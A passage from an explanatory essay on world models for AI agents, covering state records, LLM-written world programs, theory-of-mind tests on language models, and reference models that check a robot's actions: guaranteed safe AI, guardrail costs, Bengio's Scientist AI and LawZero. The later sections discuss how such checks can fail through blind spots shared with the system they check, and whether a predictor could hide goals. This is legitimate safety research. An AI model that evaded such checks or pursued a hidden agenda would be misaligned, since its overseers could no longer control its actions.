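- Preparing for reinforcement learning. Agents that first learned to predict the environment's replies did better after later training, with a gain of 15% in SciWorld.

### Keeping a record

A simulation in words keeps its state only in text, which a model can misread or overlook. *World Models for Web Agents* gives the example of an agent that puts an item in a shopping cart, fails to recognise that it is there, and tries to add it again. An explicit record could prevent this mistake if the agent wrote "cart: one disk" after the first click and checked that entry before clicking again.

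Companies have begun to build records into their products. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. OpenAI says that its programming tool, Codex, used to summarise a long session whenever the window filled up, and that each summary could lose details such as why an earlier fix had failed. With GPT-6 Astra, Codex can keep notes from one window to the next, and the model can search earlier windows for details missing from the notes. These notes persist and can be updated, but they are free text, and nothing guarantees that the model will correct an old note when the facts change. They therefore only partly meet Marcus's demand for stability.

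A complete record of a situation also doesn't guarantee that a model can predict what each action will lead to. In Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles*, models get the exact position of every piece and must find the best move. When the test came out in December 2025, the best model solved fewer than 40% of the puzzles. Five experienced chess players each tried a sample of about 20, and the two best got 75% right.

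A specialised network attached to a language model can supply both a record of the chess board and a judgement of the position. Queen, a chess model from Princeton, connects a small language model to a network taken from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), Queen has a rating of 2697. Without the network, the language model had a rating of 514 and lost all 32 of its games. These ratings don't show how much a record of the board would help by itself, because the network also judges positions.

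### Writing the world model as a program

A program can store the state of a world and predict how that state will change. It also avoids much of the frame problem, since a variable keeps its value until a line of code changes it. Cyc's staff had to write their rules by hand, but a language model can now draft such rules.

In "From Word Models to World Models" (2023), Lionel Wong and others had a language model translate English into a probabilistic program, which can contain random choices. In one example, a tug-of-war tournament, the program gives each player a random strength and some chance of being lazy in any match. The language model translates "Tom beat John" into a condition that Tom's side pulled harder in that match, and "How strong is Tom?" into a query. In the simplest method, the computer runs the program many times, discards the runs that break a condition and averages Tom's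 strength over the rest, so the language model doesn't have to calculate the estimate itself. The paper illustrates the idea with examples, so it provides little evidence of how often the translation would go wrong in ordinary use.

WorldCoder, which Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis introduced in 2024, learns its program by acting. Suppose, in an invented example, that a robot's first program contains this rule:

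```
if action == "open cupboard":
    cupboard = "open"
```

The robot tries to open the cupboard, but it stays shut. The system shows the language model the rule, the prediction and what actually happened, and the language model writes a new version:

```
if action == "open cupboard" and holding == "key":
    cupboard = "open"
```

The system then runs the new program on every step it has recorded to check that the predictions that used to be right still are. If any are now wrong, the language model tries again.

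WorldCoder looks for a program that fits the robot's past observations and also implies that the robot can reach its goal. The second condition is needed because a rule that a cupboard never opens would also fit the observations, and a robot with that rule would stop trying to open it. If the program is too optimistic, following its plan produces an observation that contradicts it. In simple grid worlds, this method took far fewer actions than standard reinforcement learning.

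A single program becomes hard to repair as it grows, and WorldCoder's programs could not represent chance. PoE-World, by Wasu Top Piriyakulkij and others (2025), instead combines many small programs, each covering one regularity, such as a ball bouncing off a wall:

p(next state) ∝ p₁(next state)^θ₁ · p₂(next state)^θ₂ · …

Each program gives its own probabilities, and its weight θ determines how much they count, so a bad program can lose its influence without anyone rewriting the others. Suppose one program gives a probability of 0.9 that the ball will bounce and 0.1 that it will pass through, and a mistaken one gives 0.2 and 0.8. With both weights at 1, the products are 0.18 for a bounce and 0.08 for passing through, so the combined probability of a bounce is 69%. If observations of the ball reduce the mistaken program's weight to 0.1, this rises to 89%.

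In tests on the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World learned a usable model from a short demonstration. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of the screen image, so it did not have to learn to recognise the objects.

The three approaches have different strengths:

| | Predictions in words | Explicit record | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Depends on the model rereading its own text correctly | Good, if the agent keeps the record up to date | Good, since variables keep their values |
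| Cost | Language-model calls for every imagined step | Low | High while learning the program, then low |
| Inspection | People can read the predictions but not what produced them | People can read the facts, but there are no rules | People can read and run every rule |
| Surprises | Can guess about things it has no rule for | Can store a surprise but not explain it | Wrong until someone or something revises it |

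### Errors that a program inherits

A language model that makes wrong predictions in words can write the same mistakes into a program. The usual reply is that people can test a program. A language model may answer differently when a question is reworded, so one correct answer is weak evidence that it will be right the next time. A deterministic program always gives the same result for the same state and action. A computer can check it against thousands of recorded steps in seconds, and a corrected rule stays correct until someone changes the code.

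Testing can only find mistakes that the recorded steps reveal. If the robot has tried the cupboard empty-handed and with the key, the record fits both a rule that the cupboard opens when the robot is holding a key and a rule that it opens when the robot is holding anything. To tell them apart, the robot would have to try the cupboard while holding something else, such as a spoon. WorldCoder's optimism encourages some experiments of this kind, but only when they might lead to the goal.

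Tests also help little with facts the program leaves out. Reiter's axiom for broken objects failed if a cat could push a glass off a table, and a program written by a language model can have the same gap. If the program has no variable for water on the kitchen floor, its predictions of where the robot will go may match every recorded trip until the robot slips. The failed prediction would show that a rule was wrong, but the language model could not write a better one until it was told that the floor was wet.

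## From 2023: tests of whether language models track other people's beliefs

A robot that knows the kitchen floor is wet may also need to take into account that someone else doesn't know. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether language models can work out what such a person believes, mostly with stories adapted from psychology. A model could pass these tests without using this ability when it decides what to do, and it could pass them by a different method from the one people use.

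### Popcorn in a chocolate bag

In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave several models 40 false-belief tasks. Some were modelled on the Sally-Anne test. In one, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. Others involved misleading containers. In one of these, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", can't see inside, and reads the label. The model had to complete a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag.

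The first version of GPT-3, from 2020, solved about 40% of the tasks, and the version from November 2022 solved 90%. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of learning language, because human writing is full of characters who believe different things. Bubeck and colleagues went further and concluded that GPT-4 has "a very advanced theory of mind", according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025).

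Soon after Kosinski's paper first appeared, Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed details of two of its stories so that the old answer became wrong. GPT-3.5 mostly kept giving it:

| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
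| A friend whom Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
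| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is where John left it | 99% |

The last case is a little unfair, because the story adds that neither man knows what happened while he was away. The others are clear mistakes, and Ullman argued that they should count for more than the successes. If a machine answers a hundred small multiplications correctly but fails on 213 × 261, nobody should average the results and say it is 99% successful at multiplying.

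Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a model might fail the transparent-bag story because it lacks the concept of transparency. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, found some support for this. They changed the story in small steps and traced many of the failures to models not inferring that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. This explanation attributes those failures to a lack of common sense about objects rather than of theory of mind, so it does little to defend the model. It also doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 answered as if Sam could read when the story said otherwise.

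Kosinski's better answer was the stricter test in the revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. Each false-belief story now came with three near-copies in which the character's belief is true. In the popcorn task's three copies, Sam looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains. Each of the four stories also had a version with popcorn and chocolate swapped. After each of the eight stories, the model had to complete one sentence about what was in the bag and another about what Sam believed. It had to complete all 16 sentences correctly to pass the task, so a model that always assumed the character was mistaken would fail every task.

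The November 2022 version of GPT-3 fell from 90% to 20%, which supports Ullman's suspicion about models of that generation. GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%, about the level of six-year-olds in earlier studies, most of which were scored more leniently. But the scoring exaggerates the gap between the two models. If errors were independent, a model that got 90% of the individual answers right would solve only about 19% of the tasks, and one that got 98% right would solve 72%.

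### Lisa and the curtains

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 with 1,907 people on five tests. These covered false beliefs, irony, hints, stories about things like misdirection, and faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. People and all three models were nearly perfect on false beliefs. GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hints and the misdirection stories, but clearly worse on faux pas.

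In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains in her new house. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls the curtains horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 identified the remark as hurtful to Jill, but usually answered that the story did not make clear what Lisa knew.

GPT-4 might have failed to infer that Lisa didn't know, or it might have inferred this but avoided giving a definite answer. To find out which, Strachan and colleagues asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 answered correctly every time. They attribute its earlier caution to training meant to stop models from making unsupported claims.

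Llama 2 had beaten people on the original faux pas test, although it was the weakest model on most of the others. The right answer to the key question was always that the speaker did not know, so a model could score perfectly by always giving that answer. The researchers therefore wrote six new stories, each in three versions where the remark implied that the speaker didn't know, that the speaker did, or neither. GPT-4's answers shifted between versions in the same directions as people's, so its low score on the original test came from caution. Llama 2 did not distinguish the neutral version from the one implying knowledge, and it reported an offensive remark in every story, including those without one. Its high score came from a bias toward answering that the speaker did not know.

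Strachan and colleagues also tested alterations like Ullman's. The GPT models did badly, but the 757 people who took the same test failed on half of the alterations. Ullman had assumed that such changes would not matter to anyone with a theory of mind. A model's failure on an alteration is therefore weak evidence that it lacks a theory of mind, unless people have passed the same one.

### Who was in the room

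Stories often announce who saw what. People in a conversation have to keep track of this for themselves, so Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANToM*, tested models on 256 written conversations that characters leave and rejoin. In one, Kailey goes to get a coffee, and while she is away Linda tells the others that her new dog is a golden retriever. The model reads everything and then answers several types of question:

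- What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is?
- Who knows the breed? Does David know it?
- Given that the dog is a golden retriever, who knows this? Does Sally?

All of these questions depend on who was present when Linda described the dog, so a model that had worked out who was there should answer them all correctly. When told to reason step by step, GPT-4 answered every question correctly in 26.6% of the question sets in June 2023, but the same version did so in only 14.8% in October. People did so in 87.5%. A common mistake was to list absent characters among those who knew what she had said.

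The comparison favours people somewhat, because they answered three types of question and the models had to get five right. If people's errors were independent, they would have scored about 80% on five types, still three times GPT-4's best score. Training a small model on similar conversations raised its score to 53.7%, although it matched people on individual types of question. It had apparently learned to answer each type better without learning how the answers relate to each other.

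More layers of belief did not make the questions harder for GPT-4. In June 2023, it correctly answered 63.8% of questions about what a character believes and 66.7% of questions about what one character thinks another believes. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) tested inferences up to the sixth order, which involve longer versions of chains like "I think that you believe that she knows". GPT-4 matched adults overall and beat them at the sixth order. Programs that calculate every possible belief become unmanageable after a few levels. A language model can instead look back at the written chain, most of which a person has to hold in memory.

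### Mouldy crisps at the checkout

People use their idea of someone's beliefs to predict or judge what that person does more often than they ask each other to name those beliefs. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on this with 1,147 two-sentence stories, each with three questions. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and takes it to the cashier.

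1. Mental state: is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? No, because she can't see through the can.
2. Behaviour: will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? She will pay, because she doesn't know about it.
3. Judgement: Mary pays. Was that reasonable? Yes, for the same reason.

The story doesn't describe what Mary sees or thinks, so the reader has to infer that the can is opaque. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on each question.

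| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Scores far below 50% cannot come from guessing. The models seem to have judged Mary by what the story had told them, not by what she could know. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When told to think step by step, it gave reasons why this would be safer but did not mention that the neighbour did not know about the snake.

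As with the car wash, the models often had the relevant fact and did not use it. When the researchers put Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own answer about awareness back into the prompt, its accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. The reminder helped GPT-4o less, and its accuracy on judgement rose only to 42.2%. Some of the remaining errors may come from the word "reasonable", since buying mouldy food is a bad outcome even when nobody is to blame, but this can't explain the errors on behaviour.

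The high scores on the first question may also overstate what the models can do. Every story is about someone who doesn't know something, so the right answer is always no. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored 91.8% on that question but did no better than guessing on the judgement question. A model that always answered that the person doesn't know would score well here, as Llama 2 did on the faux pas test.

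Leading models can nevertheless now name a simple false belief in most cases. On *OmniToM* (2026), which has models spell out and classify characters' beliefs, GPT-5 scored about 86 out of 100 on false-belief stories for identifying both the type and the source of a belief. GPT-5 still had trouble applying such a belief in August 2025, and progress up to then had been uneven, since the older o1-preview did much better. Companies have released several generations of stronger models since, so GPT-5's 40% is a poor guide to how the best models perform now.

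### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

A question about Mary has one right answer, and Mary does not react to it. In a game, a player has to act on a prediction and then cope with the result. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict what others will do literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to them functional theory of mind. They measure the second by regret, the reward a player misses by not making the best response:

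Δ = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ), summed over all rounds *t*

Here rₜ is the player's reward in a round, and r*ₜ is the reward it would have got from the best strategy against that partner.

Their simplest test was 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always makes the same move. A win earns 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always plays rock, the best response is paper every time, which earns 1 point per round. Choosing at random earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 point per round.

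Llama 2 70B correctly predicted 96.8% of its partner's moves. If it had played the winning reply to each prediction, its regret would have been 0.05 per round. Its actual regret was 0.97, barely better than choosing at random. A simple program that learned from a table of past moves had a regret of 0.08.

Some of this gap has little to do with understanding other minds. When Riemer and colleagues told a newer model, Llama 3 70B, what its partner was about to play, its regret was still 0.24, even though choosing paper against a known rock requires no theory of mind. They suspect that the models had trouble reasoning over a long record of rounds.

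A later reasoning model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, closed the gap against fixed partners, with a regret of 0.07. When asked to predict those partners' moves, it got only 63.7% right, so a model can also play well while predicting badly. It was unreliable against partners that responded to its moves, in the style of tit-for-tat. Its regret against them rose to 0.91 in rock, paper, scissors. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating, its regret was 4.79, compared with 0.25 for the table program. In a third game, where players try to coordinate on one of two options, it beat the table program against these partners.

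GPT-4 showed a similar split in a coordination game called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players prefer different concerts but would rather go together than apart. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, it could name taking turns as the solution when asked, but did not take turns during play.

Newer tests include this kind of interaction. *MINDGAMES* (2026) is an online arena where models play games of hidden information, cooperation and deception, sometimes for several rounds against the same opponent. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) describes a test in which a model that accepts images as well as text has to influence a partner's beliefs through movement, expressions of emotion and, every third round, conversation. Attributing ignorance to everyone would help a model little in games like these, because a partner's knowledge changes during play.

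### Whether models do it as people do

People find false-belief tasks hard partly because they have to set aside what they know about where the marble is. Strachan and colleagues suggest that a language model may not have this difficulty, because it has no body and no point of view to set aside. The errors on SimpleToM suggest that models do have it. A model that expects Mary to report the mould is treating the story's facts as if everyone knew them, much as a three-year-old does with the marble.

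Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested whether GPT-4o has a consistent model of how mental states cause behaviour, whether or not that model resembles the human one. Such a model should, as inverse planning does, both predict actions from beliefs and infer beliefs from actions. GPT-4o came close to human judgements on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one, and its predictions of actions often did not match its inferences about mental states. The finding is about a 2024 model, but it shows how a system could do well on separate questions without using one consistent model to answer them.

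In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose studying language models the way researchers study animals. Tests of apes and birds have become steadily better at ruling out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, though no single experiment settles the question. Researchers can also examine the internal workings of language models.

### How a network looks up a belief

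Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, examined Llama 3 70B as it read very simple stories. In a typical one, Bob fills one container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. Asked what Carla believes is in her container, the model should answer "coffee". Asked what she believes is in Bob's, it should answer "unknown". The experiments suggest that the network finds a drink in four steps:

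1. It gives each character, container and drink a tag for its place in the order, first or second.
2. At the word for each drink, it stores the tags of the character and container that go with it.
3. When a question names a character and a container, it carries their tags to the end of the question, looks back for the drink stored with the same tags, and retrieves that drink's own tag.
4. It uses the drink's tag to look back again and fetch the word itself.

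The best evidence comes from an intervention on the last step. The researchers prepared another story in which Carla comes first and pours tea. They copied the network's activations at the end of this story's question into the same place in the original, where the right answer was "coffee". If the activations already contained the answer, the output should change to "tea". This happened only with activations from layers after the 56th. With activations from layers 34 to 52, the network answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. At that stage the activations evidently contained only the tag "first", and the first drink in the original story was beer. Matching familiar phrases would not explain this answer.

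If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla, the network creates another tag linking the two. When the question is about Bob's beliefs, the network uses this tag to fetch information about Carla's actions. Prakash and colleagues found the same general pattern in two other models and in a different set of stories. They studied only stories that the models got right, so the mechanism doesn't explain mistakes like the one GPT-4o made about the snake.

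The first four steps could also be used to find which guest ordered which dish, so they are not specific to minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) tested this more directly in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, mainly using Qwen2.5-14B. They found a group of attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words, that respond when a representation no longer matches the world. These heads respond when Sally's belief is out of date, but also when a photograph is, such as one showing a glass on a table after a cat has knocked the glass off. The same pattern appeared in tasks without any natural language. Much of what a network does to pass the Sally–Anne test therefore applies to outdated representations in general, although the experiments don't rule out other parts that deal only with beliefs.

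## From 2024: checking an AI's actions against a reference model

A language model can have the fact it needs and not use it, as when GPT-4o predicted that a neighbour would keep away from a snake hidden in a toolbox. One remedy is to have another system check each action before it happens. Several groups have proposed this since 2024, and their designs share the same basic steps:

1. An acting system, such as a language model in control of a robot, proposes an action.
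2. A reference model, which is a model of the world separate from the acting system, predicts the consequences.
3. A rule permits or refuses the action, depending on the prediction.

Suppose a kitchen robot proposes to carry a pan of boiling water past a child. The reference model predicts a 2% chance of a scald, and the limit is 0.1%, so the rule blocks the action. The robot then has to wait or propose another route. The shopping agents that simulated the checkout before paying used a simple version of this design.

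A check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the system it checks. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) cite a rule from safety engineering: if two components each fail independently once in *n* times, they fail together once in *n*² times. A robot that proposes something dangerous once in 100 actions, with a check that misses one danger in 100, would do harm once in 10,000 actions. But if the two systems learned from the same text and share blind spots, the check might miss half of the robot's dangerous proposals, and the robot would do harm once in 200 actions. This is a reason to be cautious about using one language model to check another.

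### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee, such as a proven upper limit on the probability of harm, and not just a record of passed tests. They compare this with the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Their name for the approach is guaranteed safe AI, and it has three components:

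- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, including how uncertain those effects are.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces evidence, which other people can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

For the robot with the pan, the world model might describe how hot water spills and where a child could be. The specification might require that the chance of scalding anyone stays below one in a million per trip. The verifier would then try to prove that the robot's route meets that limit.

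Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Some of the levels are:

| | World model (0 to 5) | Safety specification (0 to 7) | Verifier (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 0: none | 0: none | 0: no quantitative guarantee |
| Low | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can interpret | 2: ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | 1: improvised tests |
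| Middle | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: logic, with neural networks to recognise some human concepts | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| High | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | 9: a proven limit on the probability of failure |
| Top | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world | 7: everything people might want, in every context | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

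A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. A video generator or a language model that predicts in words would be a level 1 world model. World models that a language model writes as programs could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them.

Dalrymple worked at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder that set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach.

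One argument for a separate world model is that it may be much simpler than the system it checks. The rules of chess fit on a page, which is far too little space to explain how to play well. A person can therefore use the rules to check whether a move is legal without understanding how the player chose it. The argument is weaker outside games, because nobody has a similarly short set of rules for what can happen in a kitchen.

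Proofs were another obstacle in 2024, because proving even simple properties of software took specialists a lot of time. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped AI could take over most of this work. But a proof about a robot's route applies only to the kitchen as the world model describes it, and better provers don't make that description more accurate.

### LeCun's guardrail objectives

Yann LeCun would put the check inside the planner, which looks for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. His guardrail objectives add a fixed cost for unsafe results, such as moving a knife quickly near a person. In simplified form, the machine minimises:

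total cost = task cost + guardrail costs

Suppose a short route past the child has a task cost of 2 and a guardrail cost of 5, and a longer route has a task cost of 6 and no guardrail cost. The robot takes the longer route because its total cost is 6, compared with 7 for the short one. But if an obstacle raises the task cost of the longer route to 9, the robot goes past the child. Designers can prevent this by making the guardrail cost very large or by forbidding any plan whose guardrail cost exceeds a set limit.

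LeCun argues that a machine with this design could act only by minimising these costs, whereas training only makes a language model's bad outputs less likely. However, the design uses the same world model to make the plan and to predict whether it is safe. If that model stops tracking the child, neither the plan nor the guardrail will account for the child, though a separate reference model might still detect the child.

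### A predictor that considers many theories

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants the reference model to be a system with no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this system Scientist AI and describes its two parts. The world model generates theories of cause and effect that would explain the available data. The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is true.

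Bayes' rule assigns each theory a probability based on its starting probability and how well it predicts the data. The starting probability halves with every extra bit needed to state the theory, so simpler theories have an advantage. If two theories fit the data equally well but one takes ten more bits to state, the longer one is 1,024 times less probable.

Suppose the kitchen robot proposes to put a heavy pot on a shelf, and three theories fit what it has seen:

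| Theory | Probability | Chance of harm if true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shelf is sound | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| A screw is loose | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.0040 |
| A bracket has cracked | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.0120 |

The products add up to 0.0169, so the average risk is about 1.7%. A system with a 1% limit would refuse the action, even though the risk is only 0.1% under the most likely theory. Most of the estimated risk comes from the least likely theory. A network that relied only on the most likely theory would put the pot on the shelf. Bengio and colleagues point out that ordinary training encourages this kind of overconfidence, because it doesn't penalize a network for choosing one of several explanations that fit the data equally well.

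Scientist AI would treat unclear instructions the same way. If a rule against "harm" has several plausible meanings, the system would estimate the probability that an action violates at least one of them, and the rule would block the action if that probability is too high.

Bengio and colleagues think an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, goals, and ways to affect the world. Scientist AI would have the intelligence, but its only outputs would be probabilities, and it would carry no memory from one question to the next. Its training would also distinguish "someone wrote that the shelf is safe" from "the shelf is safe". A language model that learns to continue people's sentences may pick up their motives along with their knowledge, whereas Scientist AI would treat those sentences as evidence to explain. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares it to a psychologist who can study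 a sociopath without acting like one.

A prediction can still change what it predicts, as when an election forecast affects how people vote. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest predicting what would happen if nobody saw the prediction. A guardrail can avoid part of this problem by predicting what would happen if the robot went ahead, whether or not the rule then blocks the action.

### A more cautious rule and what it costs

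An average can badly underestimate the danger in a particular case. If the bracket has cracked, the risk is 60%, far above the average of 1.7%. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for estimates that are unlikely to be lower than the true risk.

Their simpler rule finds the theory with the largest product of probability and harm, and uses that theory's estimate of harm. For the shelf, this is the cracked bracket, so the estimate is 60%. The proof assumes that the observations are independent and come from an unchanging source, so the true theory eventually becomes the most probable. From then on, the chosen theory is no more probable than the true one, but its product is at least as large, so its estimate of harm can't be lower. The proof doesn't show how many observations this takes.

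For situations that change over time, they propose another rule. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest estimate of harm among the remaining theories. The loose-screw theory has a probability of 0.08 out of a combined 0.98, or about 8%, and the cracked-bracket theory has 0.02 out of 1, or 2%.

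| Rule | Estimated risk | Decision with a 1% limit | Decision with a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the likeliest theory | 0.1% | Permit | Permit |
| Average over the theories | 1.7% | Refuse | Permit |
| Use the theory with the largest product | 60% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Highest risk among kept theories, α = 0.10 | 0.1% | Permit | Permit |
| Highest risk among kept theories, α = 0.05 | 5% | Refuse | Permit |
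| Highest risk among kept theories, α = 0.01 | 60% | Refuse | Refuse |

With a large α, the cautious rule is less cautious than the average. The guarantee requires α to be smaller than δ times the true theory's starting probability, where δ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If that starting probability is 0.1 and designers want 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), α must be below 0.005. The rule then keeps even very unlikely theories, and one alarming theory is enough to block an action. Both rules also assume that the true theory is on the list, so neither can account for a cracked bracket if nobody thought of one.

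The researchers tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. The average payouts depended on a hidden code of ten zeros and ones, so there were 1,024 possible codes. If a payout exceeded a certain level, the machine exploded and the game ended, so the more profitable levers were more dangerous. A game lasted up to 25 pulls, and the researchers ran 10,000 games with each rule.

The simpler rule, and the other rule with a very small α, refused almost every lever, which led to few explosions but also low winnings. When α was close to 1, the second rule refused few levers and explosions were frequent. With α in between, it performed about as well as the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The average caused no explosions when the limit was strict, so in this small world the extra caution clearly reduced winnings and had no clear practical benefit. The extra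 caution does provide a guarantee, which matters more when a single mistake would be a disaster.

The researchers also tried a rule with access to the hidden code, so its risk estimates were always correct. Explosions were still common with a risk limit of 10% per pull. If every pull has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 pulls is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. A household robot that takes 100 actions, each with a 1% risk of harm, has a 63% chance of causing harm at least once. The risk limit for each action therefore has to be far lower than the risk people would accept for a whole day.

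### LawZero

Bengio launched the organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In September 2026, Fortin's *ALL IN 2026* reported that Canada and Germany would give LawZero up to 300 million dollars.

Under the 2025 plan, researchers would in the short term adapt existing language models to explain what could go wrong with a proposed action and estimate the risk. In the longer term, they would train a predictor from scratch so that it would not start out imitating people. LawZero now describes the work as two changes to the usual way of training a leading model. The first is to label the data to distinguish claims from facts, and the second is to replace the later stage of training, which rewards good answers, with more training in prediction.

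In July 2026 the organisation published a mathematical argument that such a predictor would be very unlikely to develop hidden goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, relies on a property called consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards or penalises the predictor for the effects its answers have in the world. To cause serious harm on purpose, the predictor would have to give many false answers that fitted together. Training gives it no reason to do so, and penalises the inaccurate probabilities this would require. If the larger system has to act, for example by searching the web, the predictor checks the action first, and ordinary code that people can audit then carries it out.

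LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, occasional honest mistakes, or the safety of more capable agents built around the predictor. Honest mistakes matter for a reference model because a predictor with no hidden goals could still overlook the cracked bracket. The argument also depends on assumptions about training that LawZero has proposed experiments to test.

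A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* doubts that leaving out goals is enough to make an AI safe. The commenter argues that a powerful predictor would probably form theories about itself, and that errors in its picture of the world could have the same effect as persistent goals. Bengio and colleagues had already partly answered this in 2025. They argued that a theory containing a hidden agenda should have a very low probability, because it would take more bits to state and would usually predict the data less well. They added that this threat needs more research. Their answer also applies to the ideal calculation, which a real network only approximates.

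### Facts about people

A reference model that covers only physics would miss many kinds of harm. Suppose a home assistant sees the cat break the glass and then tells the returning woman that her water is on the table. The statement has no direct physical effect, but because of it she walks barefoot into the broken glass. To reject the statement, the reference model must predict what she will believe and do as a result.

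Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that the model therefore needs to cover social and mental facts as well as physical ones. It should also record its common ground with the user, meaning the facts that both take for granted in a conversation. When one person says "he will come", the other knows who "he" is because both have the same man in mind. Common ground also includes facts about what each person knows, for example that the other person knows there is a fire and knows that I know it.

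In Worden's architecture, a common-ground module sits between the user and the language model. It translates the words from each side into explicit facts, compares them with the facts it has already recorded, and blocks any reply that conflicts with that record or goes beyond approved subjects. In the kitchen, it would record that the glass is broken and that the woman doesn't know this. The assistant's sentence would conflict with the first fact, so the module would block it. Worden has a working computer model of how two speakers keep their common ground aligned, but calls the full module a challenging research project.

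Worden admits that nobody has a theory of society as precise as physics. Programs that infer beliefs from actions could provide part of the model, but they mostly assume that people plan sensibly. Worden suggests assigning wide probability ranges to what people might do, and accepts that the system would then refuse more actions.

Worden goes too far in claiming that language models have no facts, only patterns of words. Llama 3 70B kept an internal record of which character had put which drink in which container, and changing that record changed its answer as predicted. The best language models can also usually finish a game of chess without breaking the rules, though Worden writes that they can't. These results don't show that a model's record of a long conversation is reliable enough for safety, which is the more important question for Worden's design.

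### Can anyone have a useful theory of a network?

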